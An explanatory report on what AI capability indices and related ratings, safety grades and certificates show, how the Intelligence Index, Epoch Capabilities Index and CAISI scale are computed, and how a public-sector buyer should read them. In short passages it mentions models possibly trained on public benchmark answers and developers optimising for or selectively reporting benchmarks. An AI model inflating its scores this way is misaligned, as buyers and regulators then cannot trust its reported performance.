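# What an AI capability score can and cannot tell a buyer or regulator

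## Capability scores, safety tests, ratings and certificates: what each one judges

A capability index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number that summarises what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare models. Index makers publish the numbers as rankings. Buyers and regulators of AI products see these rankings, as well as safety grades for models, report cards for companies, and certificates. All of these can look similar, but they differ in what they judge, the evidence behind them and the consequences of a good or bad result.

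Suppose a city benefits office is choosing between two products that draft replies to residents' letters, and a caseworker will read each draft before it goes out. One product runs on the model at the top of the Intelligence Index, a public ranking, and the other on a much cheaper model well below it. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that publishes the index, describes it in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company offers the score as a way to compare language models and adds that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

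The office can learn from the index that the leading model did better across this mix of tasks under the same test conditions. That is probably relevant to how well the model handles a long, muddled case file. But half the weight goes to coding and science, which a benefits office has little use for. The tests are also mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, so the office learns little from the index about how well the model handles letters in Spanish or Arabic.

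A general performance comparison leaves out most of what the office needs to know. A member of one city's technology team told Government Technology that the team looks at a tool's purpose, its possible effects on privacy, the data it needs and the amount of human oversight. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* adds fit with existing systems, readiness for public-records requests and a clear route for escalating incidents. Even on performance, a general comparison is a poor match for the office's needs. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) draws its criteria for a suitable benchmark from the literature on public administration. By these criteria, a benchmark should be process-based, realistic and specific to the public sector, and should report metrics that reflect the sector's requirements. The office can apply the same criteria to any score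 a vendor presents.

### Six kinds of judgment

Several organizations publish capability indices. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines 41 benchmarks into a "general capability" scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calls a value on this scale "an abstract number", so it also publishes curves that convert index values into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

Unlike a capability benchmark, a safety benchmark scores harmful or unwanted outputs, refusals, or resistance to attack. For example, testers for AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, feed prompts to a chat model, record the responses, and use specialised evaluator models to identify those that violate a written standard. The grades run from Poor to Excellent and depend mostly on how the model's violations compare with those of a reference built from small, openly available models.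 A good grade therefore means that the model is comparatively low risk within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free", as MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states.

A company safety rating grades a developer for its policies and practices. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which, despite its name, grades companies and does not measure AI capability. Twice a year the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathers public documents and survey answers, which outside experts use to assign letter grades. Some of the evidence concerns products, including results on safety benchmarks, but the rest covers matters such as whistleblower protection and company structure. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, cautions that the scores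 "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production".

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives certification a stricter meaning: a statement by an independent third party that an object meets specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person or organisation. An audit is one way to gather the evidence. The auditor collects relevant information and judges how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which closed in January 2026, was a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, the organisations that vet certifiers. According to its page *What is certification?* (2021), people most often associate certification with management systems. A certificate on a vendor's website may thus concern how the vendor runs its business. ISO/IEC also note that certification does not by itself give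 the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

A procurement evaluation is the buyer's own assessment of a particular product for a particular job. It can include an acceptance test, in which the configured system must pass the buyer's own tasks before payment or use. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, offers a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. Assessment continues after the contract starts. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, CDDO, treats evaluation as continuous and points out that a system may do well in a lab but fail in real conditions.

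Finally, legal classification puts a model or a use of AI into a category that has consequences under law or government policy. EU law places extra duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models singled out for their capabilities or impact. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US executive order under which the label "covered frontier model" determines whether the government asks a developer for up to 30 days of access before release. The White House budget office, OMB, classifies AI by its use and requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk practices to AI that could have significant impacts when deployed.

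| Judgment | Object judged | Question asked | Evidence used | Issuer | Period of validity | Consequence of a good or bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Model | How much can it do, compared with other models? | Scores on several benchmarks | Testing company or research group | No fixed term; the scale shifts when its maker changes the tests | Higher or lower rank; no duty for anyone |
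| Safety benchmark | Model, or system with its filters | How often does it produce harmful or unwanted output? | Responses to a set of test prompts | Consortium, university or research group | The tested version only; relative grades age with the reference models | Better or worse grade; no duty for anyone |
| Company safety rating | Developer | How sound are its policies and practices? | Public documents, survey answers, expert opinion | Non-profit or other outside rater | Until the next edition, about six months for the AI Safety Index | Good or bad publicity; no change in a product's legal status |
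| Certificate or audit | Product, process or organisation, within a stated scope | Does it meet a named standard? | Documents, tests, inspections | Independent certification body or auditor | The term on the certificate | Certificate, or refusal, suspension or withdrawal |
| Procurement evaluation | Configured system and its supplier | Is it acceptable for this job? | Trials on the buyer's tasks, supplier's documents, contract terms | Buyer | The life of the contract, with repeat tests | Contract, or rejection and rework |
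| Legal classification | Model or use | Which duties apply? | Criteria in the law, such as capability or impact | Legislature or public authority | As long as the criteria apply | Extra duties, or none |

Of the four, only certificates have a fixed expiry date. Under the EU's AI Act, they last at most five years for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I and four years for the uses in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time, the body that issued the certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it.

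### Model and system

Buyers most easily go wrong about whether a result applies to the model or to the whole system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus the tools, instructions, filters and human checks used with it. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, gives the example of an algorithm inside a system that turns a bike light green at an intersection. A cyclist's safety there depends on the sensor and the signal timing as well as on the algorithm.

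MLCommons tested one 2024 model, Mistral Large, in two forms. The model received a grade of Fair through its ordinary programming interface and Good with a filter on its output. The network was the same in both tests, and a buyer who saw only one of the grades could easily have applied it to the wrong product.

Capability scores also come from a kind of system, which the tester builds. For the main knowledge-work test in its index, Artificial Analysis gives each model a tool for running code in a sealed computing environment. The model has no internet access and can't ask the user questions. The benefits office would give the model the city's rulebook and a letter template, and would have a caseworker at the end of the process. The two products the office is considering are systems, but the index ranks only the models inside them. A weaker model with a good rulebook and a good filter could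 well write better letters, though nobody can know without trying both.

### Capability and propensity

Informally, a capability is what an AI system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The system can find the best allocation but repeatedly produces an unfair or inferior one, and a higher capability score would not reveal why.

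More ability always raises the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from their results, gives the chance of success on a question as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. In this formula θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. As u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for ability.

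The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best option. A reckless chooser fails by taking the 1% chance of $500, and an over-cautious one fails by taking the certain $10.

The benefits office faces a similar problem with what these researchers call ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge. A model with too much of it will invent a deadline, while one with too little will tell every resident to telephone the office. The right amount depends on the job, so no ranking from best to worst can show which model to prefer. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its index on how rarely a model makes up answers, but a high science score can easily offset a poor result on that measure in the total.

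### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. It depends on what someone claims from the result as well as on the questions. For example, a driving theory test may be a good test of whether a learner knows about road signs, right of way and stopping distances, but it is a bad test of whether the learner can merge onto a motorway in the rain, because nobody watches the learner drive.

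*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, condenses the longer paper *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). It gives policymakers three questions to answer: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It also distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which a tester cannot. A model with a fine record in arithmetic can serve as a calculator, but that record is very weak evidence that the model is intelligent.

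By this standard, the office has an easier task than the index maker. The "intelligence" in an index's name is a very abstract construct, whereas the office wants to know what share of draft letters state the resident's entitlement correctly. It can count that if its sample of letters is representative of the post it receives.

### From measurement to decision

Suppose the office does count, and finds that two drafts in a hundred give a wrong deadline. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the drafts next. The office might accept the rate if a caseworker checks every draft. But if it plans to drop the check next year to save money, two residents in every hundred would be sent a wrong deadline and may lose a payment.

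Conformity assessment distinguishes testing from making a decision. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object. A decision is a conclusion that the object has or has not been shown to fulfil specified requirements, which are needs or expectations that someone has stated. Without a stated requirement, no such decision can be made. A capability index has no pass mark, so even ranking first on it is a measurement and not a decision that the system meets a requirement.

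A decision adds a stated use, a tolerable level of harm and someone answerable for the result. The use matters because the same measured skill at, say, sorting documents has a different significance in criminal justice than in entertainment recommendations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about capability tests in general. The tolerable level of harm is a judgment about other people's losses, and no benchmark can supply it. The GovAI Coalition makes the agency "ultimately accountable" to the public it serves, so a resident who misses a payment can complain to the benefits office but has no such claim on the company that ranked the model.

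Institutions that write benchmark guidance are fairly open about this boundary. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, leaves the interpretation of results out of its advice on automated testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects robust evaluations to inform procurement but acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A buyer ultimately needs assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is acceptable for the stated use. That confidence rests on evidence and argument, and a score can be one piece of the evidence.

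### What capability scores are good for

The most obvious use of capability scores is screening. No benefits office can try out every model on the market, and NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short. A sensible approach is to set a minimum score and keep every model above it, including cheaper ones. Screening works better with an index closer to the work the model will do. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, though with the same warning that they may not fit every use.

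Scores are also good for tracking progress. Single benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. Epoch AI designed its combined scale to allow comparisons over longer periods than any one test can cover. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, tracks progress on nine five-level scales that relate AI to human abilities. These scales "reflect the general state of the art, not specific system limitations", so they can help an education ministry plan a curriculum but can't help an office choose between two products.

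The last use of a capability score is deciding where closer scrutiny is needed. The OECD suggests that its scales can help clarify which levels of performance may raise ethical or safety concerns, and a regulator can treat a sharp rise in a model's score as a reason to order more thorough tests. Similarly, if the benefits office's supplier swaps in a newer model with a higher score, the office should run its acceptance test again, because the new model may behave differently as well as being more capable.

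## How a capability index is built and how to read its number

In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, scored 44, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A US government testing centre had already given the same two models 1260 and 800. GPT-5.5 is ahead in both cases, but a reader can't tell how far ahead without knowing which tasks went into each score and how the index maker turned the results into points.

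### The Intelligence Index: a weighted average

Artificial Analysis has used version 5.0.1 of its index since November 2026. Its nine evaluations have the following weights.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce documents for simulated business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete workflows across simulated business apps |
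| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Carry out technical tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out research workflows by typing commands |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Solve physics problems |
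| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions (10%) without making up answers (5%) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 difficult exam questions without tools |

To get the index, Artificial Analysis multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products, so a gain on one test can cancel out a loss on another. Suppose a new model solves four more of the 40 physics problems than its predecessor. That is a gain of 10 percentage points at a weight of 10%, or one index point. If its rate of made-up answers also rises by 20 percentage points, at a weight of 5%, it loses one index point and has the same index as its predecessor. The new model would be considerably worse for the benefits office, which needs correct deadlines and doesn't use physics.

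A score also depends on the scoring rules inside each evaluation. In GDP.pdf, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for the task. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each, so an answer that meets 12 out of 13 scores zero. AutomationBench-AA gives zero to a model that breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, however much of the task it finished. These rules make sense when one error spoils the result, but a model that scores 30% under them may still have done useful work on the tasks it failed.

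AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because part of its grading is choosing the better of two models' work. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into an Elo rating, as used in chess, then converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. A model rated 1000 gets 0.25, which is worth 3.75 of the 15 available index points. Another 100 Elo points add 0.75. If the company had divided by 1000 instead of 2000, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5, and this evaluation would have twice the influence on the ranking at the same official weight. In general, a benchmark that spreads models far apart moves the ranking more than one on which they all score about the same.

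Other language models do much of the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judges the answers in GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, while AA-Briefcase uses panels of models from three companies to reduce bias towards any one model family. The index is mostly text-based, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and visual reasoning separately. The company acknowledges that the index has limits but is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models.

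### The Epoch Capabilities Index: a fitted scale

A weighted average is only fair if every model is run on every test. That is impractical over several years, since old tests become too easy and nobody runs retired models on new ones. Epoch AI deals with this using item response theory. For example, if two school classes sit different exams but some pupils sit both, those pupils' results show which exam was harder, and a teacher can then compare everyone.

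Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, the number Epoch AI publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A ten-point lead on the index can mean a modest advantage on one kind of task and a very large one on another. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

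Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Epoch AI's software searches for the values that best account for all the scores at once. Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't affect the fit, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't affect it either. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 means only that a model is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

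Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for every model except the two anchors. This range should contain the model's true value with 90% probability if the statistical assumptions hold. The anchor models lack an interval only because Epoch AI fixed their values. To appear in the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for estimating ability, since models with a wide range of abilities would get them.

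Old scores shift because Epoch AI fits all the values jointly. If several weak new models do well on a benchmark that had looked hard, the software lowers its estimate of that benchmark's difficulty. The scores of older models that did well on it then fall slightly, even though nobody has retested them.

The formula predicts an average, and individual models can differ widely from it. In an earlier Epoch AI data set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had an index value of 136.2, and a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning had 136.4. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude scored 22% and the DeepSeek model scored 51%. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

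### CAISI's scale: odds of solving a task

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, uses a simpler form of the same method. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) treats each task as an exam question and leaves out the slope:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The simplification makes the points much easier to interpret, because a given gap in capability between two models stands for the same odds ratio on every task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and under this formula they equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their capabilities.

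CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point gap means tenfold odds, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The odds ratio for any gap is 10^(gap/400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 1.15, and 10^1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, and DeepSeek's are 4/14, or about 0.28. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so DeepSeek's success rate is 0.28/1.28, or about 22%. The DeepSeek evaluation states a rounder rule, threefold odds for every 200 points, which gives an odds ratio of 12.5 and a success rate of 24%.

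The same fourteenfold difference in odds can mean a small or large gap in success rates, depending on how hard the task is. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, the formula puts DeepSeek's success rate at about 88%. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the formula puts DeepSeek's at about 7%. Fourteen times the odds therefore doesn't mean fourteen times as many tasks solved, though it is easy to misread that way. A buyer whose work is mostly easy for both models would hardly notice the gap.

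It is also wrong to apply the ratio to a whole benchmark. Imagine a test made up half of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time and half of tasks that it solves 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 would average about 75% and DeepSeek about 47%. In odds, that is a ratio of only about 3, although the ratio on every single task is 14, because averaging over easy and hard tasks narrows the gap. This is one reason why most of the differences in CAISI's results look smaller than the headline figure suggests:

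| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 |
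| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The other reason is that the formula assumes the gap is the same on every test, when it actually varies. The two models are level on one mathematics test and far apart on hacking challenges. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one test in the table, counts for as much as mathematics, with three. Different weights would change the 460-point gap.

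### Eight months behind, or three to six?

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models available. It based this on GPT-5, an American model with a similar score that was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report had put the lag at three to six months. In the passage, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, DeepSeek places its model above GPT-5.2 and marginally below GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning benchmarks.

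CAISI read DeepSeek's published results as putting V4 Pro about level with models released only two months before. DeepSeek itself, if anything, described the model more modestly than those results suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called the company's estimate of the gap broadly consistent with a US lead of roughly seven months, and ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* said the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

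Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its overall suite before seeing the results. Within that suite, the average gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is 35 percentage points on the top three tests in the table and 4 on the other six, so an evaluator who left out those three would have found the two models rather similar.

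Outsiders can't fully check two of the tests that show large gaps. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and had not published the tasks or a detailed description when it released the results. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are "semi-private", so only a few third parties may have seen them. A US government body is thus using partly secret tests to grade a Chinese company's product against American ones, and readers have to take some of the results on trust. The widest gap, however, is on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, although it estimated DeepSeek's score there from a subset of the tasks.

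The case for unpublished tests is that it is harder to train a model on their answers. Once tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. The two software tests come closest to a fair check of this, and the gap is 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which isn't. V4 Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

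This evidence is only suggestive. The two software tests use different kinds of task, and DeepSeek may be worse at the kind in PortBench. The mathematics tests could not have shown a large gap, because both models score at least 96% on all of them. CAISI's figure seems the better guide to long, unfamiliar technical work. Even eight months may make little practical difference for answering familiar types of science question, and a buyer could reasonably choose based on price.

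### What to check beside the number

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index in 2026. Version 5.0, released in October, dropped four evaluations, added three and replaced the physics test with a harder one. The new physics test leaves out the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the harder one. An index score in a vendor's September brochure is therefore not comparable with one in a November ranking, even for the same model.

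Models have versions too. CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 in April, while *Results*, a list from the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, gives 61.3% for a V4 Pro release of August 13. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since CAISI averages task results differently. But a buyer who sees only the name "DeepSeek V4 Pro" cannot tell which of the two releases a vendor's product contains.

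A score's date matters even when the version stays the same. Epoch AI's scores change as new results come in, whereas Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase result when it adds the model to the index. Anyone who quotes a score in a tender or policy paper should record the day they looked it up.

CAISI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, both with 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 51 ± 54 points, which is too uncertain to show which model is more capable. CAISI treats them as similar and compares their prices. By the same calculation, the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is 460 ± 40 points. This gives an odds ratio between 11 and 18, so on the task that GPT-5.5 completes 80% of the time, DeepSeek's success rate would be between 18% and 26%.

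Error bars express uncertainty about the score on a given set of tests, run in a given way. They do not include uncertainty from the choice of tests, which in DeepSeek's case made a difference of far more than 28 points.

**Reasoning setting.** Many models can spend more or less computing time working through a problem before they answer. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the competition mathematics problems without extended reasoning and 78% with it. Rankings usually show a model at its highest setting, which can be slow and expensive. If the benefits office's supplier runs the model at a low setting to save money, the published score doesn't apply to the model as the office will use it.

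**Test setup.** The software around a model can change its score as much as a new generation of the model would. ARC-AGI-3, also from ARC Prize, is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% without naming the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only in a special setup, adapted to let a model use features that its developer designed for it.

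ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. Reasoning settings also matter much more in the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

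OpenAI had objected to the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so low. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any one provider's settings keeps the comparison fair. It has since decided to report both results on its leaderboard, labelled by setup.

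Both sides have a point, because the two setups measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets from a product that uses those tools. A buyer should ask which setup the vendor's product resembles. A score quoted without its setup can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a sentence that does not mention the setup. A reader who compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would credit the new model with an improvement that is partly due to the software around it.

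Smaller differences in setup also affect scores. In its GLM-5.2 work, CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt. Artificial Analysis warns that its GDP.pdf results are not directly comparable with those of Surge AI, which created the test, because the two companies feed documents to the model differently and use different judges.

Developers can choose which results to publish, so scores from someone else are more trustworthy. Epoch AI accepts some developer-reported scores but also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose operators publish results whether good or bad. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the research paper behind it, although Epoch AI runs the index independently.

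Evaluation Cards, a public collection of test results for thousands of models, separates developers' own results from independent ones and shows how much of the test setup each source has disclosed. Only about 3% of the scores in the collection have complete documentation of their setup, so an outsider could not exactly repeat the test behind most published scores. According to the site, a blank should be read as "not reported" rather than as a low score or a clean record. A buyer can ask the vendor to fill in the blanks, and a vendor who ran the test should be able to.

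### What a score allows one to say

CAISI's results support the claim that in April 2026, at high reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 solved more of the tasks in this set than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. They also support, with somewhat less certainty, the prediction that GPT-5.5 would do better on new tasks of the same kinds. The results would not support either claim if it didn't specify the tasks.

Ratios of index scores are meaningless because the zero point is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. No index can therefore show that one model is twice as intelligent as another. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and another model at 800, but this does not mean GPT-5.5 is 58% more intelligent. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, none of the odds would change, but the 58% difference would shrink to 26%. On the Intelligence Index in mid-2026, the same two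 models scored 55 and 44, a difference of 25%.

Differences between values are more meaningful, but a small difference on the index can be a large one on another measure. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is roughly how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. By that relationship, a model that moves from 150 to 155 gains about 3% on the index while its time horizon roughly doubles.

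The essay *General capability* argues that there is no good scale for general capability, and that an index measures a tendency to get high scores on benchmarks. Benchmarks depend heavily on the models available when they are made, so an apparent acceleration can be an artefact of the measurement. Epoch AI, by contrast, compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability behind many separate skills. A buyer does not need to settle this disagreement. On either view, a model that does better on dozens of varied tests is a reasonable candidate for a trial, but its index value doesn't show how well it will do a particular job.

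These numbers give even less support to the claim that a model is safe. The tasks mostly reward finishing the work. A few penalise made-up answers or careless side effects, but their weight is small, and none of the three indices reports how often a model helps someone who asks for something harmful. A higher score may even be a reason for more caution, since a model that is better at hacking challenges is more useful to criminals as well as security teams.

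## Checking whether a score predicts performance on the buyer's own work

Suppose a vendor tells the benefits office that its product runs on the top model in a public index. To expect good letters from it, the office has to make three inferences: from the index to the benchmarks closest to its work, from those benchmarks to skill at that type of task, and from that general skill to performance with this city's rulebook, residents and standards. Each inference can fail even if the other two hold.

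Small weaknesses also multiply. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) gives a rule of thumb for tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. If a test loses 30% of its validity because of how its tasks were written, 20% because its users are simulated and 25% in grading, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, is left. Caban calls the rule a heuristic and not a theorem, and could not quantify the grading loss for any of the benchmarks examined. The same reasoning applies to the office's inferences, since a conclusion that depends on three fairly good inferences in a row can still be poor.

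### From the index to a benchmark

An overall score doesn't show which tests a model did well on. Epoch AI also calculates its index for single fields, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A software team that chose by overall score would have bought the model that did slightly worse on software tests.

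A buyer can avoid this mistake by looking up the results for each test. For the benefits office, the most relevant test in the Intelligence Index is probably AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects. But even a model that leads on the relevant test can fail most of its tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, an earlier leader, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks, and no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

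### From a benchmark to a type of task

A benchmark's name is only its maker's claim about what it measures. OSWorld, for example, is a benchmark for computer use, but Epoch AI (2025) found that it relies on simple tasks and that success often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. Such problems are common. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart list the latest verdicts from Epoch AI's reviews of benchmarks: one verified, three flawed, and four with too little information to judge. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

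Researchers can also check statistically whether benchmarks measure what their labels say. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark, and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in nearly the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark.

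Rankings on capability benchmarks often agreed as strongly across concepts as within them, so a good result on a "reasoning" benchmark may not be evidence of a distinct reasoning skill. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly.

Some benchmarks looked mislabelled. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model. If a vendor offers the office a BBQ accuracy score as evidence that the model's letters will treat residents fairly, the score may mostly show that the model reasons well.

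Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because two test makers can sensibly define reasoning in different ways. The researchers left out any benchmark that needs human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so their results provide little evidence about long agent tasks, which now make up much of the Intelligence Index.

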